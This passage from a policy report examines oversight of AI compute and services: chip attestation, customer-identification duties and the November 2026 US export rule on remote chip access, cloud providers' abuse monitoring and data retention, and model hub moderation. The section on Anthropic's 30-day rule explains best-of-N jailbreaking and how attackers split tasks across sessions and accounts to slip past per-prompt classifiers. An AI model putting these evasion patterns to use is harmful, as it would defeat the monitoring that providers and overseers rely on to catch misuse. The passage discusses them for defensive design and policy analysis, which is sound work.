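| Identify and stop one particular model | Not possible |

The experiments of 2026 strengthen the evidence that a host can recognise training, but they don't affect the last two rows. Training a model on medical notes can produce the same power cycle as training one on the genetic sequences of viruses. Some laws depend on the type of training data, such as the revoked US order, which had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A host could not have verified a developer's claim that it had used no such data.

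Hosts could inspect the code and data directly, but Heim and colleagues consider this unacceptable. Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except as needed to maintain their systems or obey a legal order, and customers entrust them with valuable secrets on that basis.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing can help check some of these facts without giving the host access to the customer's code and data. It runs them in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that is isolated from the rest of the machine. Even the provider's administrators can't read them during processing.

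The same hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running. Ansari's April paper describes how this works on the Nvidia H100. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then signs a report with its key. Another processor in the machine verifies the report. An outside party that trusts the manufacturer can then trust the report without trusting the customer or the host.

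This means a host can no longer inspect a suspicious job, even if a government orders it to. It can't search the machines for a banned model or examine the training data. It still knows how many chips the customer has, for how long, and how much power they draw, so compute accounting remains possible.

A customer could prove particular facts and keep everything else secret. It might show that it ran a required safety test and what the result was, that it left out a prohibited data set, or that its training stayed below a legal limit. A host could require such proof before renting out a large cluster. If the proof is optional, confidential computing mainly protects the customer's secrets, and a regulator learns less than before.

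The technology isn't ready for the largest jobs. Relying on a 2025 report, Ansari wrote in an April paper that Nvidia's version didn't yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, so Ansari judged that attesting it still needed research and development.

Serving a model is an easier case, and Ansari estimated in the September paper that attested inference would be widely available within two to three years. Google was already renting out confidential virtual machines in May 2026. Yet none of the four services Ansari examined (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's and AWS's) let API customers obtain proof that a particular model had produced an answer inside a protected environment. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, since the underlying technology exists.

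Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older system of this type, by observing side effects of its calculations or deliberately causing faults. If a cryptographic method built into the chip becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the hardware. An attestation also only identifies the software, so it can confirm that a developer ran a given safety test, but someone still has to judge whether the test was good.

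Another proposal, proof-of-learning, checks a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier then repeats the training for a few of these intervals and checks that the resulting weights match the saved copies. This could show how a developer trained a model, but the verifier needs the data and the weights, so the parties would have to agree on a computer they all trust. Ansari also places this method at the research stage.

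### Privacy

A host can tell from chip-hours and traffic, without looking at customer files, when a company is training a new model and roughly how large it will be. This information would be useful to a competitor, and some hosts develop AI models themselves.

Governments may also want this information. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 US authorities ordered Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Foreign customers might reasonably fear that a state would use AI oversight for spying. Under European privacy law, a host that collected personal data for billing may also need a separate legal basis to use it to check compliance with AI rules.

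Heim and colleagues reply that only very large corporate users need checking. At the peak speed assumed earlier, a customer would need about 1,300 H100s running perfectly for 90 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The host could exclude from checks anyone who used less computing power than that. To find the remaining customers, it would only need to add up the chip-hours it already records for billing.

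Hosts would also state in their terms of service what they collect and why, and would report to the government only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For less risky activities, occasional checks could replace continuous monitoring.

This answer is weaker if the required computing power falls, because a lower threshold would include smaller companies and universities. It also applies less well to serving models than to training them, because users generate the activity on a chatbot's chips.

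How much the host learns about those users depends on how closely it measures. Rahman and Tajdari sample power, temperature and memory use once a second, and describe these readings as privacy-preserving because they don't include the content of a job. More detailed measurements can reveal far more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered models' designs and weights from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a model were active.

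That last finding is relevant to an option in Ansari's September paper. Many large models consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given piece of text, and the paper lists logging which experts are active to classify what people use a model for. If someone can reconstruct the text from such a log, the log needs the same legal protection as the users' messages.

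## What must compute providers know about their customers?

Usage data can show a compute provider that a customer is training a large model, but not who that customer really is. The account might belong to a shell company, or to a reseller with customers of its own. Banks use "know your customer" (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it will do with the service. Since 2021, US officials and lawmakers have tried several times to give compute providers a similar duty. The broadest version now in force, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is an export control aimed at companies from China and other listed countries. It applies whether or not the customer's AI model is dangerous.

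### Proposals from 2021 to 2024

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC checks for AI computing in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers, and to adjust it as the technology changed. Above the threshold, providers would verify who their customers were, keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme was meant to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them, and to warn the government of sudden advances in AI, whoever made them. US rules have made much more progress on the first purpose than on the second.

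Part of the legal basis already existed. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It also required companies that owned very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

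Commerce put the identity checks and the training reports into one proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, from a student abroad renting one small server to a laboratory renting thousands.

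Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left the 2021 order in place, but it has not led to a general requirement that US hosts identify their customers.

California came closer to a duty based on safety. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a section on operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed assumed earlier. The duties began when a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to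 shut down everything the customer was running on the cluster.

These duties applied to American and foreign customers alike. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings. Newsom did not discuss the cluster duties in his veto message.

### Export controls reach rented chips

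The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, took a different approach in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened the controls on chips and added one on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

The export control on model weights affected cloud providers because a foreign customer could train a model on rented American machines and then copy the weights abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that an IaaS provider might in some cases have aided a violation of the export rules. In those cases, the provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if the rules required one.

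Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A 2023 rule stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips, even for use in other countries, but they could apparently still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. Chinese customers used some of those chips remotely, and smugglers probably took others into China.

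In December 2025 the Trump administration began to allow some advanced chips into China, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that under a rule of 15 January 2026, which set the terms, BIS agreed to consider licences for chips such as the Nvidia H200 case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them.

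The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The licence applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These requirements are conditions of particular licences, so they don't apply to hosts in general.

Congress was working on a broader power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, Introl reports. The act would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled hardware if its use could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The bill had not become law by November, when BIS acted without it.

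### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. The section mainly controls the supply of chips. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power.

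A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore office.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia that has served only local customers begins renting a large number of its chips to a Chinese company. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", and the operator must get a licence for it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by US companies are not exempt.

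### Twelve million, counted in chips

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a rating that BIS gives to each type of chip. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

At 16 bits the chip performs half as many operations, so its rating is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group:

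12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit with the 758th H100 that it makes available to restricted companies. The number is lower for newer chips, as National Law Review's estimates show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
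| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% utilisation, it would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. SB 1047's duties would have applied only to clusters at least about 130 times as large. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence, although that allowance was for shipments and the new limit is for access.

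A low limit makes some sense for an export control. The government wants to restrict Chinese companies' use of finished models as well as their training of new ones, and a few hundred chips can run a model for many users.

A host can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings, because data centres count as one if physical or digital links let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether a host must add together the access it gives to separate restricted companies.

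Whether a host must add its customers' computing power together could decide whether it needs a licence. Suppose the developer of Tarn, the discharge-letter model, had a Chinese parent and rented its 64 accelerators in Malaysia. If they were H100s, they would total about 1 million TPP, or 8% of the limit. Twelve such customers would total 12.2 million TPP, so the host would exceed the limit only if it had to add them up.

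### What counts as "knowledge"

A seller needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. US export law defines knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

BIS also requires a seller to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A foreign data centre that has no Chinese customers may therefore have to prove that to buy advanced chips.

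The checks extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts access by an unrestricted company that trains models for a restricted one, helps to train them, or provides models to it. For example, if a Singapore software firm ran a model in a Malaysian data centre and sold access to a retailer in Shanghai, the chip seller would have to learn about all three. Cobbe and colleagues doubted that customer checks could reveal more than a step or two of a supply chain, but the seller in this example may need to trace three.

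### The deadline and the exceptions

A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule appeared must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then isn't enough. The deadline provision doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million limit.

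BIS will judge applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained which factors it will consider, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but still has no licence when the 90 days end. A host with a large Chinese customer therefore doesn't know whether it will have to cut that customer off, but must already decide whether to prepare for it.

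The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a person sees on a shopping site or social network. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A Chinese-owned shopping app could rent thousands of chips in Thailand to recommend products, but it would need a licence to run a shopping chatbot at that scale.

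BIS reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But a host can't easily check that a customer runs nothing else. Usage data doesn't identify the model, so the host may have to rely on the customer's assurance, backed by a contract.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly to BIS. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

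### An export control, not a safety rule

BIS justifies the rule partly by dangers that also concern AI safety researchers, such as AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But whether a host's customer falls under section 744.24 depends on where the customer, a company it works for, or the ultimate parent of either has its headquarters. It doesn't depend on what the customer's model can do or whether anyone has tested it.

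The results would look odd in a safety rule. A French laboratory could rent 100,000 chips in Norway to train the world's most capable model for its own use in Europe, and section 744.24 wouldn't apply. A Chinese hospital group that rented 758 H100s in the same building to read X-rays would put the data centre over the limit.

The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule as written doesn't cover computing power rented from a US facility, even by a Chinese company. By contrast, the 2024 proposal would have put the duty on US providers.

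As of early December 2026, no US rule requires hosts to identify and check all their large AI customers for safety reasons. Kasanmascheff reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal safety standards for powerful models. The draft places its duties on developers.

The export rule could still make a safety rule easier to introduce later. Foreign data centres will have to trace who owns their customers and add up the chips each one uses. A safety regulator would need much the same records, but it would have to apply the checks to customers of every nationality and could set the threshold far higher. US data centres, where many frontier developers train their models, would lack the experience that foreign ones gain from complying with the export rule.

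### Did BIS have the authority?

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, first in a January 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. For example, a customer in Shanghai who uses a chip in Malaysia receives only the results.

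WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to extend BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because BIS is now regulating a service that companies outside the United States provide. BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, but then claimed similar power without one. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for all of the rule, though it doesn't conclude that the rule is unlawful.

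BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, and section 744.24 formally regulates the chips and what people do with them.

That defence is most convincing when a US company ships new chips to Malaysia, because this is plainly an export and BIS routinely attaches conditions about how the buyer will use the goods. It is less convincing when a Malaysian company rents out chips it has owned for two years, because an export is harder to identify. The defence is even weaker for the 90-day deadline, because WilmerHale could not find which existing prohibition those licences would lift.

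BIS has also reinterpreted the older rule. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. In May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this included such companies' offices in other countries. In November, BIS added that the phrase had always covered chips in a data centre where a restricted company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves.

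Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. It also points out that BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited the supply of such services to China. If BIS is right, an exporter that followed its published advice on cloud computing may have been breaking the law for three years.

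A foreign host might comply even if it has a good case in court, because it will want the next generation of American chips and BIS has threatened to restrict future exports to hosts that miss the deadline.

Congress may settle part of the question. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach that bill and two others on chips to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Neither house had yet voted on the final package. If the data centre provisions remain in it, they could give BIS a firmer legal basis, depending on their wording.

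### The burden on companies, and on privacy

Law firms expect the rule to be hard to follow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that hosts will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all customers. Hosts may also have to rewrite contracts, because customers that rent blocks of chips for several years have usually not agreed to disclose who their own customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule may affect companies that finance data centres as well as those that run them.

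Measuring should be the easier part, because a host only has to multiply the chips on each customer's bill by a published rating. Establishing who owns a customer is harder, but banks do it for far more customers than a large data centre has. The greatest uncertainty is about customers' customers, because a host has no contract with them and no records of its own to check. BIS could reduce the burden by specifying how much checking is enough. It is taking comments until 19 January 2027, less than a month before existing hosts need their licences.

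Another objection is that the rule may drive business away from American suppliers. A data centre that depends on Chinese customers has a reason to look for chips that US law doesn't cover. According to Katten, data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips and need a licence under section 744.24 only if they serve restricted companies above the limit. But they must still convince the seller that they are below the limit, and a supplier that didn't ask would be easier to deal with. It is too early to tell how many data centres will switch suppliers.

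The strength of the privacy objection depends heavily on how many people a scheme covers. The objection applied to the 2024 proposal because its identity checks would have included individuals abroad who rented very little computing power. Egan and Heim's threshold would have avoided most of that problem. The November rule concerns companies, and almost no individual would reach its limit, but a host that must add up the usage of small restricted customers will have to look into those customers too.

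The more serious risk under the November rule is to commercial secrets. A chip seller must collect information about a data centre's customers and be able to give it to the US government. The seller may also supply, invest in or compete with other hosts, and it would learn something about who rents from whom. BIS asks for "sufficient information" about the data centre's checks, which need not mean a full list of customers. A summary of the checks, or an outside auditor's report on them, might satisfy the rule and reveal much less, but BIS would have to confirm that it accepts either.

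## How do model API services and model hubs decide what may be run?

Knowing who a customer is doesn't tell a host how they will use a model, but a model API service can monitor that use because every request passes through software it controls. The service lists forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy, which is part of the customer's contract, and checks traffic for violations. Users of a model hub download models and run them elsewhere, so the hub has to judge the model itself, often from little more than its name, its description and other users' complaints.

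### From a rule to a suspension

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, proposed that API services monitor their customers for misuse. At the time, most of these services recognised faces, translated text or converted speech. Anyone could buy them with a few clicks, so sellers rarely learned what customers used them for. But sellers already counted requests for billing, and Javadi and colleagues suggested searching such records for "misuse indicators", patterns of use that warrant a closer look.

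Most of their examples concern face recognition. A customer that analyses many different faces may be running mass surveillance, while one that keeps searching for the same face may be tracking a person. A customer whose pictures often contain both faces and placards may be identifying protesters. Software could look for unforeseen misuse by comparing a customer's activity with its own past activity and with that of other customers. An indicator only gives staff a reason to investigate, since a customer that analyses many faces might instead be a photo library.

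A year later, Javadi, Norval and colleagues showed in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* that clustering software, which groups similar items, could help estimate how many different people's faces a customer had processed, and could separate common patterns of use from unusual ones. They also listed the choices behind any indicator of misuse, such as whether it relies on the content of requests or only on facts about them, and how long the service keeps its records. In 2026, AI companies and their customers argued over both choices.

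The large services now work roughly as Javadi and colleagues proposed, and Microsoft has described the steps in detail. Classifiers score prompts and answers by type and severity of harm. Other software then checks for patterns across a customer's requests, such as frequent harmful content or repeated jailbreak attempts. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

Microsoft may then sample the flagged prompts and answers for review. Another AI model usually reviews them without storing the text, but if its confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read them. Once Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer fails to act, or if the abuse is severe or recurs. Microsoft also runs filters that can block a single prompt or answer immediately, whatever the customer's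 history.

Review matters because some customers have good reasons to send disturbing text. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't tell malicious intent from legitimate business need, and gives the examples of police analysts reading threats and healthcare providers processing notes from crisis interventions. Suppose a hospital sends 500 notes a day to Tarn, the discharge-letter model, and 1% of them mention a suicide attempt. A self-harm classifier might flag five notes every day for years, and the hospital would look like a persistent offender to anyone who only counted flags. A human reviewer who read one of the notes would see the mistake at once, but would have to read a patient's medical record to do so.

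### What the three largest clouds scan and keep

The three largest cloud companies all scan for abuse but differ in what they store. Google's rules depend on the model and the customer's contract, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. AWS's rules vary by model, and Microsoft has one system for the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's.

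| | Amazon Bedrock (November 2026) | Microsoft Foundry, models sold directly (October 2025) | Google's Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for abuse monitoring | Nothing for most models; flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, up to 30 days | Prompts and answers set aside for human review | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days; all prompts and answers for "Advanced AI" models, up to 30 days |
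| Who may read it | AWS staff, if a classifier flags Fable traffic | Authorised Microsoft staff, if the system flags it | Authorised Google staff, if the system flags it |
| Who can avoid storage | Eligible customers, by arrangement; for Fable, only until 31 December 2026 | Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" | Customers with a master agreement, for ordinary models; projects approved by the developer, for some Advanced AI models |

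In early June 2026, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated. It stored no prompts or answers and let no employee read them, although it might share measurements from its classifiers with a model's developer. By November it had made exceptions for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a separate procedure for images of child sexual abuse, AWS may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

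A customer that handles very sensitive data can ask Microsoft not to store its prompts or have people review them. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, which for a hospital could mean more missed abuse and more false accusations.

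Google normally logs prompts only after a classifier has flagged suspicious activity. It logs everything for models on its Advanced AI list, which includes all versions of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. For one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google Cloud may log all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Software then turns them into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping pieces of text that can be used to recognise similar requests.

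These terms also changed within months. In August 2026, Google Cloud let any customer use a form to ask it not to log prompts for ordinary models, and its Advanced AI list had no OpenAI models. By late November, Google had removed the form from the terms and added four families of OpenAI models to the list.

Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms, are exempt by default from the 90-day logging. The exemption depends on a customer's contract, not its behaviour. Google may know more about these customers than about those who accepted the standard terms online, which gives some reason to trust them more. But if someone steals a trusted customer's password, Google will have fewer records to trace what the thief did.

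Even a customer with the right contract may have to change several settings to get zero data retention, meaning that the host keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, one of Google's interfaces saves conversations unless the customer turns this off, and a cache can hold data for up to 24 hours. If the model looks something up with Google Search, Google keeps the query for up to three days, and if it uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompt and answer for 30 days. Customers can't turn off storage for Search or Maps, so they would have to avoid these features.

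### Who enforces the developer's policy?

When a cloud company sells access to another developer's model, the customer must follow both companies' rules. On Bedrock, AWS looks for violations of its own terms and the developer's, and may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock. Because AWS does not share the prompts it retains, Anthropic depends on AWS to enforce Anthropic's policy there.

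Google gives the developer a larger role. Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude on Google's platform, and Google Cloud uses its own monitoring to enforce them. In August only Google ran automated investigations of the logged data for Advanced AI models, but by November the model's developer could do so as well.

Google and Anthropic give different accounts of where Claude customers' data goes. Google Cloud says customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 must let Google share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data inside Google's cloud, but a hospital would want to know which company can open the records.

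Microsoft's catalogue separates the models it sells directly from those sold by other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft monitors the models it sells directly and passes no prompts or answers to OpenAI or the other developers of those models. This monitoring doesn't cover Claude, for which Anthropic remains the data processor, although Microsoft manages the customer's identity and billing. Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells directly under its responsible AI standards, but it hasn't evaluated Claude under them. It advises customers to run their own safety tests on any model, including those it sells directly.

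A developer that sees traffic from every cloud can recognise an attacker who moves between them, and it probably knows its model's weaknesses best, but another company may then see the customer's data. If AWS keeps the data to itself, fewer people can read it, but a customer suspended from Bedrock might send the same prompts to Claude through Google, and neither cloud company would see the whole pattern. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company applies its retention rules to its most capable models on every platform to hold customers to one standard.

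### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and future models of similar ability. Business customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 had to give up zero data retention.

Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

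1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record can block more than 99% of attempts, yet an attacker who sends 300 similar prompts can still get at least one through about three times in four. If earlier prompts are recorded, software can recognise all 300 as one attack.

A service doesn't always need the full text of prompts to detect repeated violations. Before June, AWS looked for them on Bedrock using only its classifiers' measurements. This works only if the classifier flags at least some of the prompts, so it fails when an attacker divides a break-in into small tasks that each look like ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the most sophisticated misuse can also spread tasks over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's argument for keeping the text is therefore strongest for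 skilled attackers, but it relies on descriptions of attacks and gives no figures for how many a 30-day record catches.

Anthropic also limited who could read the records. By default, no employee can open them. A small group of approved reviewers may open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

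Many customers still objected. Anthropic reports that companies in regulated industries found it hard to use a model that came with data retention. They would have had to change their contracts and tell their own customers that another company was holding their data. Some also work under rules on who may read legal advice or drug safety reports, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic would not be allowed to read them.

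Competition added to the pressure when OpenAI announced on 19 August that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across related requests without ending zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers have to set up storage that they control. OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model after written notice. It would then keep that customer's data in encrypted logs on its own systems, and no person would review the logs unless the law required it.

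Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by 2 September Anthropic was retreating from its data retention requirement after customers pushed back. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the records in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer can control. Anthropic's software examines recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords, and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

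The new design separates record-keeping from access by Anthropic's staff. It should work well when a thief or rogue employee is misusing a customer's account, because the customer wants to stop them. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the customer receives the warning. Anthropic may be assuming that customers such as banks and hospitals rarely plan cyberattacks. Keeping each customer's records in a separate account could also make it harder to link the parts of an attack that uses several customers' accounts.

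The system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with zero data retention, so for some months Anthropic has lacked records that it considers necessary for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic still applies its usage policy and real-time classifiers to these customers, and can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. Other business customers remain under the 30-day rule.

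In Europe a service also needs a legal basis for reading customers' data. Javadi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a provider that monitors for misuse probably becomes a data controller, the party legally responsible for deciding how and why to use personal data. Health records and some other sensitive data need a stronger justification, which they thought would probably have to be the explicit consent of the people concerned. Tarn's host couldn't ask the patients for consent without first reading the notes to find out who they were. A law that required monitoring and protected the patients' rights could solve this problem.

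They also identified a reason for providers not to monitor how their services are used. European law protects a company from liability for content it passively stores for others, provided it doesn't know the content is illegal. Once it knows, it must act quickly. It was unclear whether API services had this protection at all, but one that did might prefer to "play dumb", since monitoring could give it knowledge that it would have to act on.

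### Why models are hard to moderate on a hub

An API service can watch what people do with a model, but a hub usually can't, so it has to decide in advance whether to offer the model at all. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, argue that this decision is harder than judging a photo or a post on social media, because a model is both content and a tool.

A model is content in the sense that people can get information out of it. GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, according to research that Gorwa and Veale cite. A model can also produce things that weren't in its training data in that form, such as a person's biography pieced together from many websites, or a new sentence in someone's voice. If Tarn's developer uploaded it to a hub, it might reveal parts of the hospital notes it was trained on, and the hub wouldn't be able to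 see this by looking at the weights.

People can use a model for things its developer never intended, so a hub could judge it by its intended use, its actual misuse or its possible uses. Gorwa and Veale compare these choices to legal rules based on intent, knowledge and strict liability, which holds a person responsible regardless of intent or knowledge. Intended use is the easiest to judge, because developers usually describe it. A hub has to investigate what happens outside its site to find actual misuse, and test the model to learn what it could be used for.

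### Hugging Face

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum known for far-right hate. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on the forum. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

Hugging Face had no detailed content policy at the time. Its terms let it remove anything at its "sole discretion". Three days after the model went online, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in a public discussion that it could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and one-click deployment. Staff later decided to block access completely. One of them explained that they had found no licence or access control that would limit the model to research. One user objected that "a model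 is a tool" and that this one might also have helped researchers who study how to detect toxic speech.

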